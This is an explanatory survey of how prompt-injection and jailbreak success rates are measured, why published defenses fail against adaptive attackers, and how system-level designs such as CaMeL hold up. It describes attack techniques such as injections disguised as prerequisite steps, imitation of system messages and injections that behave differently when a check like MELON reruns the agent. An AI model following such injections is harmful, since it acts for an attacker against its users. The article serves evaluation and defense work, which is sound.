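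Future AGI calls the 15 attempts adaptive, which would make 0.7% a much stronger result. Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind say the Arena scores come from transferred attacks. Their account is more likely to be right, and by their account the figure shows resistance to existing attacks rather than to attacks developed against Gemini 4 Argon itself.

The fall was much larger for Gemini, from 45% to below 1%, than for Claude, because Opus 4.5 already scored 2.5% on a collection that included the attacks developed on that model.

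A model can also have a low average score and still be vulnerable to the most dangerous attacks. Only 44 of the 2,679 attacks came from Opus 4.5, and those transferred best. If 26 of those 44 (59%) succeeded against a new model and every other attack failed, its overall score would still be below 1%. For a defender, a separate score on the 44 would be more useful than the overall average.

### Developers' scores for 2026 models

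Other developers also report low attack success rates for their 2026 models, but on different tests. According to figures OpenAI published in October, GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct injections and 97.13% of indirect ones, which reach an agent through outside content (Cross, 2026, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*). VentureBeat reports that Anthropic's additional safeguards made an adaptive attacker less successful against Claude Opus 4.8 on coding tasks.

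| Model | Test | ASR | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | Gray Swan's benchmark, 15 attempts | 0.7% | Future AGI |
| GPT-6 Sol | Indirect injections | 2.87% | Cross |
| Claude Opus 5 | Collection of attacks, 15 attempts | 2.0% | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Adaptive attacker, coding, one attempt, no safeguards | 7.03% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | The same, with safeguards | 2.09% | VentureBeat |

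The failure rates in the table are not a reliable way to rank the models. GPT-6 Sol's rate is four times Gemini 4 Argon's, but OpenAI may have used harder attacks or allowed more attempts.

Developers don't agree on who the attacker is. OpenAI reports direct and indirect injections separately, and its failure rate for indirect ones is almost 300 times the rate for direct ones, so a combined figure would hide a large difference. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) defines hijacking as an attempt by malicious tools or users to pull the model away from the task in its system prompt, which covers both kinds.

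According to the scores, the leading developers' newest models resist most of the injections in the developers' own tests. Comparisons over time are most reliable within one developer's model series and on one test, as in Anthropic's comparison of Opus 4.8 with Opus 5.

### Repaired, or only recognized?

If old attacks almost never succeed against a newer model, its developer may have fixed the weakness, so that the model no longer follows instructions it finds in emails or web pages. Or the model may only recognize known attacks, like Model 2 in the "marmalade" example.

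Developers can train agents to recognize known injections. Google says it continuously finds and catalogs new injections against its Workspace products, through its own testers and outside programs, and builds defenses against them. Gray Swan gave the developers who took part in the Arena the attacks that had succeeded against their own models. This is sensible security work, but it makes later scores on the same attacks less informative.

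In the Arena, attacks succeeded least often against coding agents, at 2.5%, compared with 4.8% for tool-using agents. Familiarity may also explain this difference. Dziemian and colleagues built the coding scenarios from real transcripts and suggest that the scenarios may resemble the models' safety training more closely, but they didn't test this.

The two readings make different predictions once a test goes beyond the saved attacks.

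| Test on the newer model | Weakness repaired | Known attacks recognized |
|---|---|---|
| Saved attacks | Fail | Fail |
| New attacks, same attacker and budget as on the older model | Mostly fail | Succeed about as often as before |
| Planted instructions with harmless goals | Ignored | Often followed |
| Innocent text that resembles a known attack | Handled normally | Often treated as an attack |

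Release dates can also help show whether a model's resistance is general, as they did with the jailbreaks published after GPT-OSS-120B. Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, the same month as GPT-5.1, which joined the Arena partway through. Gemini 3 Pro could not have been trained on attacks written after its release, so at least some of its resistance to the Arena's attacks must be general.

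Kurakin and colleagues designed their test around harmless goals. The planted text is an instruction to make a tool call that is unrelated to the user's request but may do no damage, such as logging a blood pressure reading while the agent is booking a tutoring session. Security knowledge might lead a model to refuse to leak a password simply because leaking passwords is bad, but it doesn't help the model resist a harmless instruction. To resist, the model has to ignore the instruction because of where it came from.

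Their attacker also writes new injections for each target. With Gemini 3.8 Flash as the attacker and 150 queries per scenario, it broke 89% of the scenarios on Gemini 3.6 Flash, 30% on 3.7 Flash, 27% on 3.8 Flash and none on Gemini 4 Argon. The attacker stayed the same across targets, and its goals were harmless. Because the injections were new, recognizing old texts can't explain the improvement. Recognizing broader strategies still could, because the attacker started from a list of strategies that had worked on an older Gemini model. Argon may also differ from the cheaper Flash models in ways other than age.

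The repair isn't complete, however, since a stronger attacker did break Argon in some of the same scenarios.

Anthropic's results for Opus 4.8 are less conclusive. The model failed far more often in the browser tests without safeguards than against the collection of attacks. According to VentureBeat, the browser tests used professional red-teamers and 129 web environments that Anthropic had kept out of the model's training. The model may have failed more often because the environments were unfamiliar, or because skilled people were attacking it in a different setting.

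A cleaner experiment would have the same attacker use the Arena's strategies to write new injections, half with harmful goals and half with harmless ones, and run them with equal budgets against Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 4 Argon. If Argon resisted the new injections as well as it resists the saved ones, that would be good evidence that Google had repaired the weakness those strategies exploit. If it resisted only the harmful half, the low score would be due more to the model's knowledge of what attackers usually want.

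## How much of the change lies in the test and not in the model?

Using a different judge, allowing more attempts per request or changing the system prompt can each shift the attack success rate (ASR) of the same model by tens of percentage points, as much as many of the changes that papers credit to newer models. Running old and new models through the same test avoids most of this problem, but the judge may still make more mistakes on one model than on the other.

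### A success rate that nobody could confirm

One early jailbreak paper reported that translating harmful requests into Scots Gaelic got past GPT-4's safety training 43% of the time. Its examples included the beginning of an answer about making a bomb. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce the result in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*. The full answers they got were mostly empty or incoherent, and contained nothing usable about explosives. Anyone who compares the published 43% with a strict test of a newer model will see a large improvement, even if the newer model is no safer.

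Many automated judges at the time counted any reply that didn't refuse as a successful jailbreak. Souly and colleagues had people rate 1,361 replies from 0 to 1 for how far the jailbreak had worked, then compared nine automated judges with those ratings. The table shows five of the nine. The last column compares each judge's ranking of the jailbreak methods with the people's ranking, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse.

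| Judge | Average error | Agreement on ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases | +0.48 | −0.39 |
| GPT-4 with a rating prompt | +0.21 | 0.16 |
| OpenAI's moderation filter | −0.16 | −0.10 |
| HarmBench classifier | +0.01 | 0.82 |
| StrongREJECT with a rubric | +0.01 | 0.85 |

The phrase search overestimated success by almost half the scale and tended to rank the jailbreaks in reverse order. Souly and colleagues found a likely reason when they applied the same jailbreaks to harmless exam questions. GPT-4o tended to score lowest under the jailbreaks that best suppressed refusals. A judge that only checks for refusals therefore tends to give the highest scores to attacks that damage the answers.

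### Good judges can fail on other attacks

A judge's labels may match people's on one set of replies but not on another. In the 2024 comparison, a fine-tuned version of the StrongREJECT judge had almost no average error. For *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), people labeled 6,642 replies that this version had marked as harmful, all from four open-weight models. They agreed that only 1,437 of them, or 22%, were harmful. (The paper swaps the percentages for the two groups, but its counts are clear.)

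The Best-of-N attack is part of the problem. It tries up to 10,000 random variations of a request and keeps the result the judge scores highest. Even a judge that wrongly flags only one harmless reply in a thousand will almost certainly flag at least one if it sees 10,000 of them. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Best-of-N had the highest attack success rate (ASR) according to the judge, but the lowest after the researchers multiplied each ASR by the share of flagged replies that were really harmful.

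The researchers also ran four other judges on a sample of the labeled replies, half harmful and half harmless. On average, the judges did little better than chance. The HarmBench classifier correctly classified 45% of Llama-3.1-8B's replies to plain requests and 58% of Gemma-27B's. Using several judges didn't solve the problem, because sometimes nearly all of them agreed on the wrong answer.

These accuracy figures don't describe ordinary use, because the sample leaves out every response that the first judge labeled harmless. Those responses include plain refusals, which any judge gets right, and any real successes that the first judge missed, so the sample can't show how many it missed. In a small check, *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) found the HarmBench classifier 82% accurate and another judge, ShieldLM, 69% accurate. Even that gap is enough to distort a comparison between two papers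 that use different judges.

### A fall caused by the judge alone

Chouldechova and colleagues give a formula for the effect of judge errors when each request gets one attempt. Let α be the true success rate, TPR the share of real successes that the judge recognizes, and FPR the share of failed attempts that it counts as successes. The expected result is:

measured ASR = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

In an invented example, a researcher tests an attack on an old model in 2024 with 200 harmful requests, and the attack truly succeeds on 60 of them (30%). Another researcher repeats the test on a new model in 2026, and the attack again truly succeeds on 60. The first researcher measures success by searching the responses for refusal phrases, while the second uses a careful language model as the judge.

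| | Old model, phrase search | New model, careful judge |
|---|---|---|
| True successes | 60 of 200 | 60 of 200 |
| Successes recognized (TPR 90%) | 54 | 54 |
| Failures counted as successes | 70 of 140 (FPR 50%) | 7 of 140 (FPR 5%) |
| Measured ASR | 124 of 200 = 62% | 61 of 200 = 30.5% |

The ASR seems to have halved, although the models are equally vulnerable. If both researchers know their judges' error rates, they can recover the true rate:

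α = (measured ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

This gives (0.62 − 0.50) / 0.40 = 30% for the old model and (0.305 − 0.05) / 0.85 = 30% for the new one.

The invented error rates are realistic. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) checked two automated judges, a phrase search and GPT-4, against three human annotators on 100 replies. The phrase search wrongly counted 53.2% of failures as successes, while GPT-4 did so for 4.8%. Both missed 13.2% of the real successes.

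Keeping the same judge doesn't fully solve the problem. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which Claude 2.1 had an unusual way of responding safely. Both of the study's judges, one rule-based and one using GPT-4, often misclassified these responses as compliance, an error they rarely made with other models. A new model that refuses in an unfamiliar style could therefore appear less safe than its predecessor.

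However, judge error is unlikely to explain the steepest falls. In the Jailbreak Foundry tests, the same judge scored the attacks on GPT-4o (74.5% success) and GPT-OSS-120B (9.1%). If the two models were equally vulnerable and the judge recognized 90% of real successes, it would have had to count about 73% of the failed attacks on GPT-4o as successes, and none of those on GPT-OSS-120B.

A test can also include requests that the model's developer doesn't clearly forbid. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten supposedly forbidden requests about political activities from a large jailbreak study. Answering one would clearly have broken OpenAI's policy, answering two clearly would not have, and the other seven were borderline. Policies also change. Souly and colleagues note that OpenAI lifted its ban on military uses of its models, so a later model that answers an old test question on that subject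 may be following the new rules.

### Luck and repeated attempts

A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so the same prompt can fail once and succeed the next time. *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) tested 20 open-weight models on 10,329 prompts, made by combining 33 jailbreaks with 313 harmful requests. Each model answered each prompt ten times. A judge scored every response from 0 (harmless or useless) to 1 (fully helpful with the harmful request).

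For most prompts, all ten scores were the same. But nearly one prompt in five got both a 0 and a 1, and for about a quarter, the lowest and highest scores were at least 0.75 apart. Angell and colleagues don't say which of the 20 models these figures cover. Some of the variation may also come from the judge, which was a language model.

Angell and colleagues note that two versions of GPT-4 still gave varying responses with the randomness set to zero, so they report both the average and the highest of the ten scores. Anthropic similarly reports success rates both by attempt and by scenario.

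Repeating a plain request can work nearly as well as a jailbreak. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 plain requests to Llama-2-7B 50 times each, with increased sampling randomness, and got at least one success on 83% of them. An earlier study reported 31% for the same requests with a single attempt each, and 88% for its best jailbreak with about 50 attempts. The two studies' judges weren't identical, but they were similar enough for the comparison to suggest that most of the jailbreak's apparent advantage came from repetition.

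Small request sets also add noise. If two models both have a true ASR of 50% and each is tested on a separate set of 50 requests, their measured rates can differ by as much as 20 points by chance (the 95% range). With 313 requests each, the range shrinks to about 8 points. Testing both models on the same requests narrows the range further, because some requests are harder than others for every model.

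### One model, many system prompts

Companies usually deploy a model with their own instructions, but jailbreak tests often use the default configuration. Park and colleagues tested what happens when only the system prompt changes. They used three published attacks to write prompts against seven older open-weight models in the default configuration, then reused those prompts unchanged under new system prompts. Each new system prompt described one of five personalities, such as a conscientious or an extraverted person, and said nothing about safety.

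The largest increase was on Llama-2-7B, where one attack's success rate rose from 2% to 58% with the conscientious personality. The largest decrease was on Llama-3.1-8B, where another attack's success rate fell from 54% to 2% with the agreeable personality. In 18 of the 21 combinations of model and attack, at least one personality raised the success rate above the default. Without a jailbreak, none of the harmful requests succeeded under any of the prompts.

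The system prompt can also change the result of a comparison between generations. These are the rates for one of the three attacks, called LAA:

| System prompt | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 2% | 88% | 90% |
| Conscientious | 58% | 76% | 86% |
| Extraverted | 16% | 80% | 38% |
| Neurotic | 44% | 72% | 72% |

Llama 3.1 is about as vulnerable as Llama 3 with the default prompt, but its attack success rate is 42 points lower with the extraverted prompt. Llama 2 is the most resistant of the three in every row, but its lead over Llama 3 ranges from 18 to 86 points.

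These numbers also changed with the requests, so they aren't properties of the personalities, or even of the models. On two other request sets, Llama-2-7B stayed at 0% with every prompt, and Llama 3.1 was more vulnerable than Llama 3 with both the default and the extraverted prompt. Park and colleagues scored those sets with a phrase search, so the judge changed too. Under LAA, the system prompt made little difference for three of the seven models, because the attack nearly always succeeded on them anyway.

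Everyday instructions had similar effects. Across 15 role descriptions from a public collection, LAA's success rate on Llama-2-7B ranged from 10% for an executive assistant to 86% for a creative writing coach. Raising the sampling temperature, which controls randomness, from 0 to 1 also increased the default rate from 2% to 20%.

People who run open-weight models also often quantize them, storing the weights with fewer bits to save memory. In *Chasing Shadows*, Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025) put a secret key in models' system prompts and made 1,000 attempts to extract it, using 16 kinds of attack. The original CodeLlama-7B revealed the key in 18% or 19% of attempts. A 4-bit copy from one source revealed it in 15%, and a 4-bit copy from another source in 58%. Using fewer bits didn't always make a model more vulnerable, since one 2-bit copy of Llama 2 resisted the attacks better than the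 original.

### Models that change under the same name

A name such as "GPT-4" can refer to several versions of a hosted model. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, using a popular role-play jailbreak on 100 sensitive questions. The March version of GPT-4 answered 78% of the questions, and the June version answered 31%. GPT-3.5 hardly changed, going from 100% to 96%. People labeled all the replies, so a different automated judge can't explain the fall.

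OpenAI offered both versions under separate dated names at the time, so researchers could state which one they had tested. If they wrote only "GPT-4", readers can't tell whether a later result reflects a new generation of model or an update three months later.

Updates can also make a model easier to attack. In the secret-key test by Evertz and colleagues, attacks succeeded 4.6% of the time on the November 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo and 16.1% on the January 2024 version.

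Evertz and colleagues also reviewed 72 papers on language models and security that leading conferences published in 2023 and 2024. About half studied attacks on the models or their safety, and the rest used models for work such as finding software bugs. Fifty-three papers described their models too vaguely for readers to identify the exact model, and nine more did so for part of the work. None of these 62 papers discussed the problem. In 34 papers, at least some conclusions extended to models that the researchers hadn't tested. The review covers papers only through 2024, so reporting may have improved since.

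A hosted judge can change as well. Evertz and colleagues ran a published hate-speech detector on different versions of GPT-4. The detector found 82% of the hateful posts with the June 2023 version and 41% with the January 2024 version. If a jailbreak judge changed in the same way, the measured attack success rate could fall by half with no change in the tested model.

Eventually the provider withdraws the old version, and nobody outside the company can repeat the original test. Evertz and colleagues tested every version of GPT-3.5 Turbo that OpenAI still offered, but neither version from the 2023 comparison was among them. *A Coin Flip for Safety* avoided proprietary models partly for this reason. It also reports that submitting harmful requests often got accounts suspended, which can cut a test short and bias its results.

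### Controls for a fair comparison

A comparison across model generations should control for each of these effects:

- Test the old and new models in the same period, with the same requests, harness, sampling settings and exact, dated versions. Include the attack's original target, to confirm that the attack still works as published.
- Give every model the same number of attempts. Collect several responses to each prompt, and send the plain request equally often to see what the jailbreak adds.
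- Repeat the test with several ordinary system prompts, including one from a real product.
- If the attack method writes its own prompts, run it afresh on each model as well as replaying the saved prompts.
- Score all the replies with one judge whose weights the researchers hold themselves, so that no provider can change it.
- Have people label a random sample of both flagged and unflagged replies, without knowing which model wrote them. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting the judge's errors separately for each model and attack method.

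The labeling takes little work. If a judge wrongly flags about 10% of failed attempts as successes, a random sample of 140 failures per model is enough to estimate that rate to within five percentage points.

If the old model is no longer available but somebody saved its replies, the new judge can rescore them. Without saved replies, an open-weight model from the original study can serve as a reference. Suppose a 2024 paper reported an ASR of 60% on a hosted model and 50% on an open one. In 2026, the same attack scores 20% on the hosted model's successor and 25% on the open model. The open model's weights haven't changed, so the new test must be stricter. If the new test would also have halved the old hosted model's score, to 30%, the real improvement is from about 30% to 20%, rather than from 60% to 20%. This correction is rough because the stricter test may not have affected both models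 equally.

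## How often do published defenses fail when the attacker adapts, and which ones hold?

Most published defenses fail when an attacker adapts to them. In a 2025 test by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, adaptive attacks broke all 12 defenses tested, succeeding against most of them more than 90% of the time. The defenses that have held up best use ordinary code to limit what an agent can do or what text it can send out, rather than trying to recognize attacks. These limits often stop the agent from finishing legitimate tasks as well.

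### The precedent in image recognition

Small changes to a picture can make an image classifier mislabel it. Many research teams published defenses and reported that these stopped the known attacks. According to Ma and colleagues, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) then broke many of the defenses by adapting the attacks to them. Other researchers began to run adaptive tests on their own defenses, but Tramèr and colleagues (2020) still broke thirteen that had been through such tests.

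An adaptive test is therefore weaker evidence when the defense's designers run it, because they may miss the attack that works. Nicholas Carlini worked on both of these studies, and he and Florian Tramèr later worked on the 2025 test of language model defenses.

### Twelve defenses and one attack loop

Nasr and colleagues chose 12 defenses from four families, some against jailbreaks and some against prompt injections:

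- Prompting defenses add text to the model's input. Spotlighting uses markers to separate trusted text from untrusted text, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the outside content, and RPO adds a prompt optimized to block harmful requests.
- Training defenses (Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign) fine-tune the model on examples of attacks.
- Filters (Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Model Armor) use a separate classifier to screen text.
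- Secret-knowledge defenses (Data Sentinel and MELON) run a hidden check that the attacker isn't supposed to know about.

All the attacks followed the same loop. The attacker proposes candidate texts, scores them by running them against the defended system, and uses the most promising to update how it writes the next batch. The researchers built four versions of this loop. The first uses the model's gradients to decide which words to change, and the second trains an attacker model by reinforcement learning. The third is a search in which Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrites the best candidates, with up to 800 queries per scenario. In the fourth, people wrote the attacks, with more than 500 participants competing for $20,000 in prizes.

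The table gives the results of the search on AgentDojo tasks. The target was Gemini 2.5 Pro, except for MetaSecAlign, which is a fine-tuned Llama model.

| Defense | Static ASR | Adaptive ASR | Tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 73% |
| MetaSecAlign | 5% | 96% | 73% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 39% |
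| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 59% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 39% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 58% |

MetaSecAlign's developers had reported a 2% attack success rate against static attacks. The other four defenses did no better on their own benchmarks. The attack trained by reinforcement learning succeeded 98% of the time against RPO and every time against Circuit Breakers, StruQ and Data Sentinel.

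PIGuard resisted best, but with it the agent completed only about half as many ordinary tasks. Spotlighting barely helped even against the static attack.

The choice of model can hide a weak defense. On GPT-5 Mini, the static attack never succeeded, even with no defense, so any defense tested that way would have looked perfect. The search succeeded in 75% of the scenarios with no defense and in 47% to 81% with a defense added, depending on the defense.

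People did better than the search. At least one participant succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both attempted, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. This comparison favors the people, since many of them worked on each scenario and the search ran only once. The best individual who attempted all 29 succeeded in 75%.

### Why each family failed

Prompting defenses remind the model of the user's task. In a typical successful attack, the injection presented the attacker's task as a step the agent had to complete before it could finish the user's task, so the reminder gives the model no reason to refuse.

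Training defenses train models on a fixed collection of attacks. Nasr and colleagues found that their attacker usually got past these defenses by imitating system-level messages, which the training had not taught the models to distrust.

Filters are neural networks too, and an attacker can search for text that they misclassify. Many of the successful injections read like ordinary office notes, so a filter strict enough to catch them would also block a lot of genuine mail.

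The two secret-knowledge defenses failed in different ways. Data Sentinel asks a model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the incoming text, and treats the text as unsafe if the model doesn't repeat the key. The attacker got around this by redefining the user's task instead of openly replacing it. MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless request to summarize the data. If the agent makes the same tool calls again, the data must have caused them. On Llama-3.3-70B, the search succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker didn't know about MELON. Once the attacker knew how MELON worked, it wrote injections that behaved differently in the second run, and the success rate rose to 95%.

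*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that all four families fail because they judge whether the outside text looks or behaves like an attack, and the attacker controls that text. None of them checks whether the agent's next action follows from the user's request, which the attacker can't change.

Ma and colleagues' results support this explanation. With PIGuard protecting GPT-4o-mini, their adaptive attacks succeeded 17% of the time when the user had specified the action and all its details. The rate was 54% when the user had left the choice of action to outside content, for example by asking the agent to do everything on an online to-do list, though there were only 24 such cases. An injection in a to-do list can be just another item on the list. Similarly, a bill with the wrong account number is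 still written like a bill, so a filter that looks for suspicious instructions finds nothing to remove.

### Tests with weaker attackers

The attacker in AutoDojo, the benchmark by Ma and colleagues, is much more limited. It doesn't know which defense it faces and sees only how many times each injection succeeded. It gets six rounds of revision, and each injection has to work across all the user requests that lead the agent to the same piece of content. Ma and colleagues tested ten defenses and five models. The table shows results for GPT-4o-mini, the most vulnerable of the five.

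| Defense | Static ASR | Adaptive ASR | Tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.6% | 52.4% | 66.7% |
| Reminder | 39.3% | 40.4% | 68.4% |
| Spotlighting | 51.7% | 46.8% | 59.6% |
| PromptGuard | 54.2% | 49.4% | 63.2% |
| DataFilter | 12.6% | 33.4% | 64.9% |
| PIGuard | 0.0% | 28.0% | 43.9% |
| Protect AI | 7.2% | 15.4% | 47.4% |
| Progent | 8.2% | 7.7% | 63.2% |
| DRIFT | 2.6% | 6.4% | 49.1% |
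| ROPE | 6.4% | 4.4% | 59.6% |
| CaMeL | 0.0% | 0.0% | 26.3% |

The last four defenses are system-level, and only they kept the adaptive ASR below 10%. In some rows the adaptive rate is lower than the static one because the attacker had to submit a newly written injection, even if an old one worked better. A real attacker could use whichever was more effective.

The choice of defense mattered much less on Claude Haiku 4.5, a resistant model, where the adaptive attacks succeeded at most 1.8% of the time with or without a defense.

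A study by He and colleagues tested seven defenses on the small model Qwen3-4B, comparing the most successful static attack on each defense with the most successful adaptive one. The average attack success rate was 21.7% for the static attacks and 41.8% for the adaptive ones. On Llama-3.1-8B, the gap was 11.5 percentage points. Both gaps are probably too large, because the static attacks ran on 420 cases and the adaptive ones on 40 cases chosen for being vulnerable.

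The effect of the budget is clearest in a test where only the number of attempts grew. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) hid three secrets in a chatbot's system prompt and had an automated attacker, posing as the user, try to extract them. They tested nine configurations with more than 20,000 attacks. Gemini 2.5 Pro, with its safety filters off, served as both attacker and target. Several of the researchers work for Swept AI, which sells security testing.

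After 250 attempts, the five defenses that relied on a single method of warning the model or screening its input had leaked something, but none had failed completely. All five gave way when the attacks continued:

| Defense | Attempts before a critical leak |
|---|---|
| Input screening | 390 |
| Security rules in the system prompt | 490 |
| Markers around the user's text | 840 |
| Ranking instructions by priority | 2,470 |
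| Security rules before and after the prompt | 2,770 |

The defenses failed suddenly, with leaks staying close to zero for a long time before a single round produced a critical one. Good results early in a test therefore don't guarantee that a defense will hold for the next hundred attempts.

Deep and colleagues conclude that every defense relying on the model eventually broke, but their own test of these defenses combined is an exception. In that test, 5,000 attempts produced 23 leaks with a highest severity of 0.10. Each secret counts for 0.30 on their scale, so the attacker never got a complete secret.

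### Why the failure rates differ so much

Adaptive attacks succeeded against PIGuard 71% of the time in Nasr and colleagues' study, which used Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 4.6% of the time in AutoDojo, which used the related Gemini 2.5 Flash. The filter itself can't explain most of this difference, because with no defense Nasr and colleagues succeeded in every scenario, while the AutoDojo attacker succeeded only 34.7% of the time.

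More rounds of revision would close only a small part of the gap. When Ma and colleagues doubled their attacker's rounds from six to twelve, the attack success rate against PIGuard on GPT-4o-mini rose from 28.0% to 30.8%. Giving the attacker the reasons each attempt had failed, including the filter's scores, lowered the rate to 23.4%. The attacker started to write injections that passed the filter but no longer worked on the agent.

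Telling the attacker which user requests each injection had worked on helped more, at least in the travel tasks, where the ASR rose from 8.6% to 15.7%. This suggests that part of the gap comes from what the attacker knows about the user. The stronger attacker could tailor an injection to one known request, while the AutoDojo attacker had to write one text for many requests.

### Is an unlimited attacker a fair test?

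One objection to the 2025 test is that real attackers rarely get 800 tries, a description of the defense and a view of the agent's tool calls. Ma and colleagues similarly argue that such a test shows whether a defense can be broken in principle, and they offer AutoDojo as a more practical measure.

Nasr and colleagues say that security researchers normally assume a well-informed attacker with plenty of computing power, so that a defense doesn't look strong only because the attacker was weak. They don't claim to measure how hard each defense is to break. In their view, a defense that fails after a day of computing on ordinary hardware doesn't offer the kind of security that encryption does.

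The attacks also needed far fewer queries than the limit allowed. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, successful searches took a median of 14 to 46 queries, depending on the defense, so a budget of 50 would have been enough for many of them.

Access is the more demanding assumption, because the attacker has to practice on a copy of the target and watch what it does. This is realistic for a product anyone can sign up for, but less so for a company's internal assistant, where an attacker might send an email and never learn what happened to it. The AutoDojo rates are a better guide for that company, although even AutoDojo assumes that attackers can count their successes.

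The objection therefore affects the failure rate an operator should expect, but the original claims still don't hold. Even the limited AutoDojo attacker often got past PIGuard on GPT-4o-mini. A filter can still be worth having, and Nasr and colleagues agree that filters stop some unsophisticated attacks.

### Does training on more attacks help?

If fixed attacks are poor training material, developers could train their models on attacks from an adaptive attacker instead. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the team that compared seven defenses, tests whether a larger supply of such attacks gives a stronger defense. It used two automated attackers, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against Qwen3-4B on 560 practice tasks. PISmith succeeded on 69% of the tasks and produced 7,132 working injections, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33% and produced 4,282.

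They then trained one copy of the model on each collection and tested both copies with three attacks that neither had seen. They repeated this with Llama-3.1-8B, and used two training methods for each model, reinforcement learning and imitation of correct actions. The table shows how many of 40 test tasks the most successful of the three attacks hijacked.

| Model and training method | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks | Trained on PISmith's attacks |
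|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 of 40 | 19 of 40 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 10 of 40 | 11 of 40 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, imitation | 6 of 40 | 8 of 40 |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation | 6 of 40 | 5 of 40 |

The larger collection of attacks produced the weaker defense in three of the four comparisons. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, notes that the test was small and used tasks already known to be vulnerable. Three of the differences were only one or two tasks, and the two collections for Llama were nearly the same size. The results are good evidence that more attacks don't reliably make a defense better, but they don't establish that more attacks make it worse.

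*PIPETTE* attributes this to repetition. Once an automated attacker finds a trick that works, such as pretending that the user's task is already finished, it earns more reward by reusing the trick than by looking for another. The two attackers include incentives for variety, but these measure wording, so an attacker can satisfy them by rephrasing the same trick. He et al. used a language model to sort the injections by technique and then judge how well those techniques accounted for a set of unseen attacks. On Qwen3-4B, the score for RL-Hammer's collection leveled off at about 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, even as the collection kept growing.

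To fix this, they reward the attacker for finding techniques that are not yet in the collection, and train the agent to check that each action serves the user's request. Attackers with about 250 attempts per task succeeded on at most 4 of the 40 tasks against each model trained this way. The hardened Qwen3-4B also completed 65% of ordinary tasks, compared with 62% for the original.

That would be much better than any model-level defense achieved in the 2025 test. But the designers tested their own design, as the developers of MetaSecAlign did when they reported 2%. The history of image recognition is a reason to wait for somebody else to attack the design.

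Training on attacks helps somewhat. In their earlier study, He and colleagues found that training Qwen3-4B by imitation reduced the success rate of a genetic search attack from 57.5% to 40.0%. When the model also learned to reason about the user's task before acting, the rate was 27.5%.

According to Nasr and colleagues, training made image recognition models truly robust only when developers kept generating new attacks against the current model, and then only against the kinds of attack they had used. OpenAI took a similar approach with GPT-5.6, which *PISmith* (2026) says was trained against an automated attacker called GPT-Red. The attacker was rewarded for successful injections and the model for resisting them. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 failed several times less often than the previous model on its hardest benchmark of direct injections, with no measurable loss of capability. That benchmark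 doesn't cover instructions hidden in emails or web pages.

### How CaMeL separates the plan from the data

CaMeL (Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) is the strictest system-level defense in the AutoDojo test. It builds on Willison's earlier proposal to split an assistant into two models, only one of which sees untrusted text. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works.

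Suppose a user asks an email assistant to summarize the unread mail and send the summary to Julie.

1. A privileged model reads the user's request and the descriptions of the tools, but none of the mail. It writes a short program, which might look like this in simplified form:

```
mail = read_unread_mail()
summary = quarantined_model("Summarize these messages", mail)
send_message(to="Julie", text=summary)
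```

2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the messages and stores them under the name `mail`. The privileged model never sees them.
3. The interpreter gives the messages to a quarantined model, which can read untrusted text but can't call any tools. The quarantined model returns a summary.
4. The interpreter keeps a record of where each value came from, so it knows that the summary is derived from the emails.
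5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the values against a security policy. A policy could, for example, forbid sending private data to anyone who isn't allowed to read it.

Suppose one of the messages tells the assistant to forward recent correspondence to an outside address. The quarantined model may treat this as a genuine instruction, but it has no way to send anything. The attacker can therefore change the summary but can't add a fourth line to the program.

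Under this property, called control-flow integrity, only the user's request and other trusted information determine which tool calls are possible. The protection doesn't depend on how well either model resists manipulation, so a more persuasive injection doesn't help the attacker, and the developer can replace the models without losing the protection. However, the interpreter must work correctly, and preventing misuse of the data also requires correct policies.

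Nasr and colleagues left CaMeL out of their test because the agent makes its plan before it reads the injection, so their attacks would have been certain to fail in most of the scenarios. In the AutoDojo test, the highest attack success rate against CaMeL on any model was 1.8%, and all the successes were in travel tasks.

### What CaMeL leaves uncovered

CaMeL protects the sequence of actions better than it protects their content. The prankster from the "marmalade" example could still get the word into the summary, because a quarantined model writes the summary from the prankster's email. A false claim or misleading recommendation could end up in the summary the same way.

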